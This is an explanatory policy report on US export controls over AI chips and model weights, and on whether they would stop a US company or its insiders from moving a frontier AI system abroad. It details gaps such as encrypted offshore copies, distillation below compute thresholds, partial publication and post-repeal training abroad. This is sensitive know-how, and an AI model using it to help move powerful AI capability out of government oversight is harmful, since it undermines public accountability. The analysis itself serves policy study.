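# US export controls on AI model weights and advanced chips, and whether they stop AI capability being moved abroad

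## How US export controls work and what moving AI abroad involves

Export controls are laws that require a person or company to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to another country. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes controls on civilian items that also have military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS has restricted the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. The Commerce Department has also tried twice to control AI models themselves. It issued a general rule in January 2025, which it never enforced and has since repealed, and an order in June 2026 against two models from the US company Anthropic.

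Suppose a private group in the United States, such as a frontier AI company or some of its insiders, holds a strong AI system. Could the group move the system out of reach of US law, and would export controls stop it? The group would move the system to a friendlier jurisdiction, meaning a country whose government would welcome the group or ask less of it. That country could easily be a US ally.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed its AI controls to limit China's access to advanced computing, not to stop US companies moving AI abroad. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) traces the controls to a rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes their purpose since then as limiting the computing power that companies based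 in China can get for frontier AI. The newest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), keeps that focus. In force since 19 November 2026, it adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain), provided that someone files the required reports. The rule therefore treats US ownership as a reason for less scrutiny, even when the US owner is the one trying to move abroad.

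### The order of questions

*Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for exporters inside the EAR, sets out the steps an exporter follows, in order, to apply the regulations. Most of the steps depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it.

The exporter first has to know whether the item is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* defines the scope of the rules. They cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is. They also cover foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content (25 percent by value in most cases) and some goods that foreign factories make with US technology.

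Items that another agency controls exclusively, such as weapons on the State Department's munitions list, fall outside the EAR and follow that agency's rules. Software and technology that the owner has published without restriction, for instance on a public website, are also outside the EAR, with narrow exceptions for some encryption and firearms files. A company that posts a model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) for anyone to download therefore generally needs no license to export them. Fundamental research that its authors intend to publish is also excluded, but the results become subject to the EAR if the laboratory decides to keep them proprietary. Neither the publication exclusion nor the research exclusion covers a closed-weight model, one whose weights the developer has not published.

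A copy of US-made weights stays subject to the EAR after it reaches another country. The host government's approval does not change this, because under Part 734 compliance with foreign law does not relieve anyone of US requirements. Moving abroad does affect enforcement in practice. BIS may investigate in another country, but it undertakes to act with due care in that country's jurisdiction and, as far as possible, within its laws.

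An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Even a pencil in Ohio is subject to the EAR. The next step is to classify the item. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The most powerful data-centre chips fall under ECCN 3A090. The January 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the largest closed models, and BIS removed that entry in November 2026. Anything that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classed as EAR99. Exporters classify their own items and are responsible for their mistakes, but they have the right to ask BIS for a classification.

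After finding the item's code, the exporter checks whether sending it to the destination requires a licence. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. A table called the Country Chart has a column for each reason and a row for each country, and an X where the two meet means that the export needs a licence. Exporters don't use the chart for EAR99 items or for a few codes whose entries name the countries directly, and comprehensively embargoed countries have separate rules.

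Everything subject to the EAR, even an ordinary item such as a pencil, is also subject to limits on who receives it and how it is used. BIS can bar particular people and companies from receiving US items, and it restricts exports for uses such as nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. For advanced chips, the recipient's ownership matters as well as its address. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), a law firm's note on BIS guidance of May 2026, explains that a company needs a licence if its headquarters or its ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin would therefore need a licence, while an American AI company's subsidiary there would not need one under this rule. Nor would an American AI company that moved its headquarters to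 Ireland, as long as it had no parent in an embargoed country.

If an export would otherwise require a licence, a licence exception may remove the need to apply for one. An exception is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 732.4 Steps regarding License Exceptions*, exceptions can overcome licence requirements based on the control list and the Country Chart. No exception overrides an order denying someone export privileges or covers a transaction that the exporter knows will lead to a violation. End-use controls and embargoes have their own, narrower provisions.

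If no exception covers an export, the exporter applies for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges the application under a set review policy. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a licence unless BIS finds a particular reason to refuse, while a presumption of denial means the applicant can expect a refusal. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way, so it gives officials the most discretion. BIS can change the review policy without changing the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this by moving certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

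BIS can also skip most of this sequence by sending an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a named item needs a licence from that moment, with no public rule or comment period. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had earlier used such letters to block chip sales to China, and he thinks the same regulations were most likely the basis for the June 2026 order to Anthropic. The current control list is therefore an unreliable guide for a group planning a move, because an item that needs no licence in the morning may need one by evening if BIS learns of the plan in time.

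### What counts as an export

Physical shipment is only one of the events that start this sequence. The table lists the main terms as the Bureau of Industry and Security uses them in Part 734, with an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically | An engineer uploads a model's weights from California to a server in Norway |
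| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | A cloud company moves servers with US chips from France to Switzerland |
| In-country transfer | Changing the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country | A data centre in Japan sells its AI servers to another Japanese company |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | A laboratory in San Francisco shows its secret training code to an Indian citizen on a work visa |
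| Foreign direct product rule | Extending the EAR to certain items that foreign factories make with US technology, software or equipment | A chip from a Taiwanese factory that relies on US tools is subject to the EAR though it never enters the United States |

Whether any of these events needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who receives it and how it will be used, not on what the event is called.

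The deemed export is the least intuitive of them, and it may be the most disruptive for AI companies. The law treats releasing technology to a foreign person as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, even if the release is only a conversation or a look at a screen that reveals the technology. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* page, the rule exempts US permanent residents and legally "protected individuals", but it still covers engineers on temporary visas. As Rozenshtein points out, a control on weights alone would hardly affect a model's ordinary users, who never receive the weights. It would affect the developer's own foreign staff, including researchers the company might need to fix the problem that worried the government.

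The foreign direct product rule brings foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction, as US origin does for weights. Without it, a chip shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in a third country might never come under US rules. For advanced chips, the rule now covers shipments to any destination. Morrison Foerster considers it a major development that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 while scrapping most of the January 2025 rule. Whether a shipment under US jurisdiction needs a licence still depends on the country and company receiving it.

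Under Part 734, sending unclassified software or technology abroad, or storing it there, does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption protects it the whole way, the encryption meets a federal standard or is equally effective, and the company does not deliberately store the file in a D:5 country. Access to the encrypted file alone does not count as a release. Using the key to release the contents, or knowingly passing it on so that they are released, requires the same permission as exporting them. An AI company could therefore keep an encrypted copy of its weights in a friendly country for years without this counting as an export. The legal question would arise when somebody there decrypted the file, which by then would already be beyond the reach of a customs officer or a court order to seize US servers.

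### The four things a group could move

"Moving an AI system abroad" can mean moving its weights, its chips, access to it, or the people who know how to build it. The rules for these differ greatly, and so do the practicalities.

**The weights** are a computer file that a group could copy across a border over an ordinary network connection. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control because they are the technology itself, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a private copy of the model. But the weights cannot run without chips, so a stolen or relocated copy is unusable until its holder finds a data centre.

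**The chips** are physical goods, and a frontier model needs a great many of them, along with buildings to house them and electricity to run them. A group would find it hard to move a data centre abroad unnoticed, but it may not have to, because it could buy or rent chips already in the destination country. If it had chips but no weights, it would have to pay for a new training run and wait for it to finish, unless it was willing to use a model that someone else had published.

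**Access** means using a model whose weights stay on a server in the United States. A person abroad sends questions and receives answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, observes that capability crosses the border while possession of the technology stays at home. Whether that counts as an export is in dispute. For a group that wants independence, access is the weakest of the four because whoever controls the servers can end it. Anthropic withdrew both of its models worldwide within hours of the June 2026 order. A group that had moved its offices abroad but left its weights on American servers would have lost access to its own system that evening.

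**People** know how to prepare the data, run the training and fix what breaks. Given enough time and chips, they can build a comparable model from scratch, though they can build very little without the chips. The EAR regulate what these people send, carry or disclose, but the definitions in Part 734 do not treat an engineer's emigration as an export. The law has, if anything, grown looser on paper. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still counted applying "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" abroad as a release of technology. The current definition lists inspection and oral or written exchange, and no longer mentions applying what one knows. An engineer who explains controlled technology to foreign colleagues still releases it. A separate rule applies to US persons wherever they live, but it covers support for weapons of mass destruction, missiles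 and certain military-intelligence work, which is far removed from building a commercial model in a friendly country.

A group need not take all four from the United States, which makes the move harder to control than a list of controlled items suggests. It could send the weights as an encrypted file, rent chips from a cloud company at the destination and fly its engineers there on commercial flights, all without shipping any hardware from the United States. BIS would have to base its legal authority over the plan on the decryption of the file, the supply of the foreign chips, or what the engineers told their new colleagues.

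## The January 2025 control on closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091, the control-list entry for closed-weight models above a set amount of training compute. It also introduced worldwide licensing and country quotas for advanced chips. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that BIS announced its officials would not enforce the rule, so exporters never had to comply. It is still the only general rule the United States has written for exporting model weights, and its details show how such a control would treat a company that wanted to move its own model.

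### What the entry covered

BIS singled out the weights because it thought the other parts of a model were easier to get. Developers often publish a model's architecture (the plan of its calculations) and supporting code, or rivals work them out, but producing the weights takes months of training on thousands of advanced chips. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily than someone who uses the model through a website. BIS also argued that, because weights are easy to copy, a single leak could give a terrorist organization permanent access to everything the model can do.

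The entry covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", and technical notes beneath it define both terms. Parameters are any values that the model learns during training. The entry therefore did not restrict the export of training code, data or the settings that engineers choose by hand, though other entries may have.

Operations are the calculations used to train a model. BIS counted those in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and in all later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task. It did not count collecting and cleaning the data. A developer had to count the calculations that the model itself required, regardless of how efficiently its chips performed them.

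According to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS based the threshold on training compute because it regarded compute as a reasonable proxy for performance. Developers also set a compute budget before training, so they would have known in advance whether a model would need a licence. BIS chose 10^26 because smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above that threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS accepted that someone might find a better measure than compute and promised to consider alternatives.

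### Counting to 10^26

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through a model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so a model with N parameters needs 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about 4N. Training therefore costs about 6N operations per token, and over D tokens the total is:

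operations ≈ 6 × N × D

The technical notes to 4E091 use the same calculation for a simple one-layer model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N is the number of active parameters.

Training a model with 10^12 (a trillion) active parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 (17 trillion) tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just over the 10^26 threshold. With half as many tokens, the total would be about 5 × 10^25, and the model would fall outside the entry. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach 10^26.

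Hardly any model had reached that total when BIS wrote the rule. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and as of mid-2025 only two of its numerical estimates were above 10^26: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the second of which it labelled speculative. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and gave no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok-3, the first public model known to exceed the threshold, came out in February 2025, after BIS wrote the rule.

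The number has grown since. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. About 30 is therefore a fair estimate for late 2026, though the projection dates from May 2025. It includes open-weight models, which 4E091 did not cover, and counts all versions a developer makes from one large training run as a single model.

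Outsiders would have struggled to check which models belonged in the entry, so BIS would have had to rely on the developers' own records. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, the two numbers used to calculate training compute. When Epoch AI has to infer training compute from test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 operations could have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26.

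### How strong models stay below the line

A threshold on training compute works best when a model's ability comes from its own training run. Much of it can come from elsewhere.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The student can learn much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the computation. BIS anticipated this. If more than ten percent of the student's training used unpublished data from a single teacher, its rule required the developer to add the operations used to produce that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher as well.

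Suppose a laboratory has a closed teacher model with 10^12 active parameters that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It uses the teacher to help train a student model with 5 × 10^10 active parameters on 10^13 tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 operations, about 3 percent of the threshold. If the teacher generated 5 percent of the student's data, the laboratory adds nothing to that count and the student is outside the control. If the teacher generated 20 percent, the laboratory must add 3 × 10^26 operations for the teacher's training and about 4 × 10^24 for generating the data. This brings the student's total to about 3.07 × 10^26, so it needs the same permission as the teacher.

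That was a serious attempt to deal with distillation, but it left gaps. A laboratory could avoid it by keeping the teacher model's share at ten percent or less, or by publishing the training data while keeping the student model's weights secret. A foreign company that distilled an American model by asking it questions over the internet could not have done the calculation, because it would not know how much computing went into the teacher model.

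Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty, because a developer can get more ability out of each operation this way than from further pre-training. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. BIS counted this as subsequent training, and its notes would usually have included the computing used for the attempts too. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores, because the usual relationship between compute and scores may not hold for them. A model with 6 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would have stayed outside the entry even if it outperformed an older model trained with twice as many operations.

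Developers can also let a finished model work for longer on each question. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of active parameters. A model with 10^12 active parameters that writes a million tokens of reasoning before it answers therefore uses about 2 × 10^18 operations, or one fifty-millionth of the threshold. None of these operations counted toward the threshold, because they happen after training.

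A group leaving the country might prefer a small distilled model anyway, since it could run the model abroad on far fewer chips. Whether the group needed BIS's permission could have depended on whether the teacher model's share of the training data was above or below ten percent.

### Published weights and the rising floor

ECCN 4E091 did not cover published weights, whatever the model's size. BIS knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 at the time, and it judged that the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks for the moment. The security rules for approved foreign data centres also include a clause protecting the intentional publication of weights. A private group could therefore have removed its model from the control by publishing the weights, but this would have made the model available to everyone, including the Chinese companies and armed forces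 that BIS was trying to keep it from.

Companies often take a published model and train it further without publishing the result. BIS controlled these derived models only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of a reference amount. According to an article in the National Law Review, the reference amount is the training compute of the most advanced open-weight model. The rule's introduction gives the fixed limit as 2 × 10^25, but the binding regulatory text gives it as 2.5 × 10^25.

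For example, a company might take a published model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and add 3 × 10^25 of its own. The added training passes the limit and the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so the company's private version would be controlled. If it had added only 2 × 10^25, the entry would not have covered its version, even though the total would have been 1.1 × 10^26.

This seems to let a laboratory avoid the control by publishing part of its work. Suppose it published a base model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and this became the reference amount. On the National Law Review's reading, it could then train the model in secret with up to 10^26 more operations, and the finished model would still be outside the control. The laboratory would no longer have exclusive use of the base model, but it would keep its latest improvements to itself and could take them anywhere.

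BIS also reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one. It therefore excluded any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published methods. Matching meant performing equally well across a set of widely used benchmarks. If matching the best open-weight model took 3 × 10^26 operations, the effective threshold rose from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26. The threshold was not supposed to fall again when training methods improved.

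A developer could determine whether its model was controlled from BIS guidance or from a technical opinion by the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS for a classification. The rule's introduction describes the excluded models as "less powerful" than the best open one, but the regulation compares the number of training operations, not ability. A closed model trained with few operations and efficient unpublished methods could have been much stronger than any published model and still fallen below the floor. The rule also made no distinction based on who published the open model, so a release by a Chinese company could have allowed American laboratories to export closed models that had previously needed a licence.

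### Licences and headquarters

By default, every export, reexport or in-country transfer of the weights of a model covered by the entry needed a licence, whatever the destination, even Canada. How the rule then treated the transfer depended mostly on a list of the United States and 18 other places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list did not include Switzerland, Singapore, Israel, Poland or the United Arab Emirates.

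The regulation set a presumption of denial for any end user whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the listed places, regardless of the end user's own address. One passage in BIS's introduction to the regulation instead applies the presumption to every application for model weights, and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) repeats that broader reading. Another passage describes a presumption of approval for applications to send weights to listed places, but the regulation contains no such presumption for weights.

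Many companies would not have needed to apply for a licence, because BIS created a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It let an exporter send controlled weights to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed place. The company could store them anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5, provided that the storage site met three sets of security conditions. The exception covered an American laboratory's subsidiary in Singapore, because its parent was American, but not a Singaporean company.

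The wording is less clear about companies with mixed ownership. The exception covered companies with a headquarters "or" an ultimate parent in a listed place, so on a literal reading it covered a laboratory with its headquarters in London even if its ultimate parent was in Abu Dhabi. But BIS wrote in its introduction to the regulation that the exception was not available to a company whose ultimate parent was outside the list. BIS would presumably have enforced the stricter reading, since the literal one would have let an owner outside the list obtain the weights through a London office.

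Exporters could use the exception to send weights abroad without notifying BIS. A company receiving advanced chips under AIA had to certify how it would use them, and for large quantities the exporter had to send BIS the certificate before the first shipment. BIS required neither step for weights. The exporter had to keep records, and the storage site needed a yearly security assessment that BIS could see.

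BIS also greatly narrowed the deemed-export rule by exempting deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed place. An American laboratory could therefore let its Indian or Chinese researchers work with the weights in San Francisco without a licence. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, so the laboratory's London office could do the same. It did not clearly cover visiting academics or short-term contractors. It also did not allow an employee to take a copy to another country, which was still an ordinary export.

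### Security conditions for storage abroad

The security conditions for weights come from the rule's guidelines for foreign data centres. BIS postponed them until 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule, to give companies time to prepare.

One set of requirements covered the building and its computer systems. The site had to meet the standard that the US government uses for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. The operator also needed a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

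A second set dealt with the weights themselves. The operator had to store them on machines that no other organization used, and to limit how fast data could flow out through every connection to them. If a connection was fast enough to copy the whole model within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Almost any useful connection is that fast. A model with 10^12 parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, and copying it in six months requires only about 63 kilobytes a second.

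The remaining conditions concerned staff. The operator had to vet everyone with access to the site or its systems and run a programme to detect insider threats. It had to turn away people who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a D:5 country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company from such a country.

These conditions would have made it hard for a disloyal employee or a hostile host government to take the weights, but would have done little to restrain the company's own leadership, because the company ran the security programme and decided who had access.

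### Models trained abroad

Weights trained in the United States are subject to the EAR because of their US origin. BIS needed another basis for controlling weights trained elsewhere, so it wrote a foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, the weights of a model that met the definition in 4E091 were subject to the EAR if they were produced outside the United States using chips or servers that were themselves subject to the EAR and in one of the listed categories.

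The control could apply even if no American company had designed the chips, since the separate foreign direct product rule for chips already covered many that were made in foreign factories. BIS believed that nobody could reach 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology. The control would not have applied to weights trained entirely on hardware outside US jurisdiction. But if a developer trained a model on covered chips and then fine-tuned or compressed it on other chips, the new version was still covered.

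For example, a French company might train a closed model in France on Nvidia chips, using 2 × 10^26 operations. The EAR apply to the weights as soon as they exist, but the company can run the model on its own servers in France without a licence because it has not exported, reexported or transferred the weights. It can send them to its office in Germany under AIA if the site is secure enough. To sell a copy to a Brazilian company, it needs a licence from BIS, which would presumptively refuse.

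An American group therefore could not have escaped US jurisdiction by leaving its weights behind, moving its engineers to Norway and training a new model there on Nvidia chips. The engineers could still have kept the new model, because a Norwegian company could have run it in Norway and shared it with companies from other listed countries on the usual security conditions. The US government would have had more say over passing it to a company from outside the list.

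BIS also tried to catch training on rented computers by warning cloud providers to treat it as a red flag if a customer from an unlisted country trained a model of this size.

### What an American laboratory could do with its own sites

The table applies the rule to a laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and a closed model above the threshold.

| What the laboratory does | Treatment under the January 2025 rule |
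|---|---|
| Answers questions from users abroad, with the weights on US servers | Free |
| Stores an end-to-end encrypted copy in Norway and keeps the key at home | Free: not an export under Part 734 |
| Lets a permanent employee from India work on the weights in San Francisco | Free |
| Runs the weights in its own data centre in London | Conditional: AIA, with the security conditions |
| Runs the weights in its own data centre in Singapore | Conditional: AIA, with the security conditions |
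| Runs the weights in its own office in Shanghai | Needs a licence |
| Gives the weights to a new, independent company based in Dublin | Conditional: AIA, with the security conditions |
| Gives the weights to a new, independent company based in Zurich | Needs a licence, with a presumption of denial |

The London entry is open to argument because, in one passage of its introduction, BIS describes exports to companies in listed places separately from exports to their sites elsewhere, which might suggest that the security conditions applied only to the latter. But the regulation allows exports of weights only through the paragraph that contains those conditions, and that paragraph makes no exception for London. For a destination like Shanghai, BIS presumes denial in the introduction, but the presumption in the regulation itself would not have applied to an American company.

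The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant to leave American companies room to operate abroad. It wrote that they might need to build large computing clusters and store models in other countries to serve foreign customers well. But a company that wanted BIS's standing approval to receive large numbers of chips had to agree not to train a model above the threshold in unlisted countries without permission. It could still run a model there, or fine-tune one with up to 25 percent of the original training compute.

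Insiders acting without their company would have been in a weaker position. A few engineers who set up a firm in Zurich would have needed a licence that BIS was unlikely to grant. In Dublin they could in principle have used the exception, but only with a guarded, independently assessed data centre. That is hard to arrange secretly or quickly, so on paper the security conditions would have blocked an improvised move even to a close ally.

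A company with money and time could instead have built a compliant data centre in Singapore, sent the weights to its own subsidiary there under AIA, and only later moved its headquarters to Singapore or sold the subsidiary to a local owner. AIA's paragraph on weights has no condition about later changes of ownership. If the subsidiary handed the file to another Singaporean company, that in-country transfer would need a licence. If the subsidiary kept the file and only its owner changed, BIS could argue that the weights had a new end user, but the text does not settle the point. By the time BIS made that argument, the model could already have been running lawfully in Singapore for months.

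## The rule's withdrawal and the law that still covers weights and know-how

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for 22 months, and for the last 18 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had publicly promised not to enforce it. BIS repealed the rule on 19 November 2026 and removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed model weights. Exporters of closed weights now must follow only the general parts of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also apply to ordinary goods.

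### From announcement to repeal

| Date | Event | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | The rule takes effect | In force |
| 15 January 2025 | BIS publishes it and gives exporters until 15 May to comply | In force, with no duty to comply yet |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to repeal it | In the regulations, unenforced |
| 12 May 2026 | Congress's auditor decides that BIS should have sent the non-enforcement policy to Congress | In the regulations, unenforced |
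| 19 November 2026 | BIS publishes the repeal, effective the same day | Repealed |

In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said only that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule and would later publish a regulation "formalizing the rescission." The headlines of Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) and Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* were therefore wrong to report in May 2025 that the rule was already gone. BIS's wording made this mistake easy to make, since it "announced" a rescission in the website version of the release but "initiated" one in the PDF.

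The auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compared the two versions in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked it whether the Congressional Review Act applied, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. The Commerce Department argued that its press release was only the first step towards a repeal. GAO agreed that the repeal was unfinished, but found that the order not to enforce was final. It concluded that the order was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted, because it suspended licensing and reporting duties for every exporter at once.

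The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because it was still law and the government has five years to bring a case. On that view, a laboratory that sent controlled weights to Zurich without a licence in June 2025 could in theory face a penalty until June 2030. A case seems unlikely, though, since the laboratory could point to BIS's public promise. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, thought GAO's decision changed nothing for companies that followed the pre-2025 rules.

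Non-enforcement also caused confusion about an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement for the most powerful chips into a section that BIS was no longer fully enforcing, and exporters asked whether they still needed the licence. BIS answered that they did, but only a year later, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

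BIS thoroughly repealed the rule's provisions on model weights. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, lists what it removed: the control-list entry, the licence requirement attached to it, the foreign direct product rule for weights, the warning to cloud providers about customers training models with controlled weights, and the definition of "model weights". BIS also removed the licence exception for weights, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), so its security conditions no longer bind anyone who stores weights abroad.

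### The argument over the rule

BIS said it dropped the rule mainly because the rule would have burdened US companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The phrase refers to the rule's country groups. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while most other countries faced caps. Germany was in the first group and Poland in the second, although both belong to the European Union and NATO.

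Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that industry critics also feared buyers would turn to foreign suppliers, who would then catch up with American ones. It notes press reports linking the timing of the withdrawal to President Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates, a second-tier country that was about to announce a very large AI campus with the United States.

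The Biden administration argued that a control on shipments to China does little if a Chinese company can get the same chips through a third country, so BIS set out to regulate where large clusters of chips and the most advanced models ended up anywhere in the world. The caps also gave Washington bargaining power, because a second-tier country or company could obtain more chips by meeting strict security standards and reporting what it did with them. Some American companies wanted controls of this kind. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reports that in March 2025 Anthropic urged the new administration to strengthen chip controls and close what it called a loophole for the H20 chip, which Nvidia was selling to China.

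Opponents could answer that the United States can pursue Chinese buyers directly without rationing chips to everyone else. BIS moved in that direction on the day it said it would not enforce the rule, when it warned companies about chips used to train models for Chinese customers. The trade-risk publisher Kharon read the new guidance as a narrower effort aimed at China's access.

Later events partly support the defenders. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names five countries where it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion, and it restricts foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. With both measures, BIS accepts that controls on China can be evaded through other countries. But it now requires these licences for five countries, whereas the old rule's requirement was worldwide, so the critics were also right that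 a much smaller rule could address some of the same problem.

The critics' fear that countries unable to buy enough American chips might have turned to foreign competitors such as Huawei is harder to assess. In May 2025, BIS also announced that using certain Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break US law, because Huawei had probably developed or produced them in violation of US controls. If companies take that warning seriously, Huawei is a less attractive alternative than the critics suggested.

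The two sides had less to say about weights. Gayed calls the attempt to police "mathematical weights" on servers around the world central planning. The defenders' best reply is that nobody can recall a copied file, so the only useful check comes before it leaves. BIS's press release gave no separate reason for abandoning the control on weights, and Morrison Foerster noted at the time that BIS had not said whether such a control might return. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models by sending the company a letter. Whatever its faults, the January 2025 rule had a threshold and exceptions that a laboratory could have read in advance.

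The rule's withdrawal came out of a dispute about chip sales and diplomacy. It also let American laboratories leave, but that seems to have been a side effect.

### What the repeal kept

BIS kept two of the January 2025 changes to the regulations: a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and, more importantly, the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for those chips.

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes advanced chips with US equipment and sends them to an American-owned company in Norway. The company does not currently need a licence for the chips, but BIS already has jurisdiction over them. It could therefore impose a licence requirement, and its jurisdiction would still apply if the company later resold the chips to a Chinese buyer.

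The equivalent rule for weights has been withdrawn, which helps a group that leaves its existing weights behind and trains new ones abroad. If emigrant engineers train a closed model in Norway on such chips, the chips are still subject to the EAR but no longer bring the weights under the regulations. As long as the engineers take no controlled technology from the United States, BIS will generally have no authority over the weights, and the engineers could send them on to Brazil or Singapore without a US license.

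### General controls on closed weights

The EAR still apply to closed weights made in the United States, and uploading them to a foreign server is an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also treats making software available for download abroad as an export, but has historically not treated it as an export when foreign users run software on a US server without receiving the code.

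With 4E091 gone, an ordinary general-purpose model has no entry of its own and falls into EAR99, the residual class. Baker McKenzie concluded as early as May 2025 that BIS had "effectively" removed the entry. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence, but several general limits still apply.

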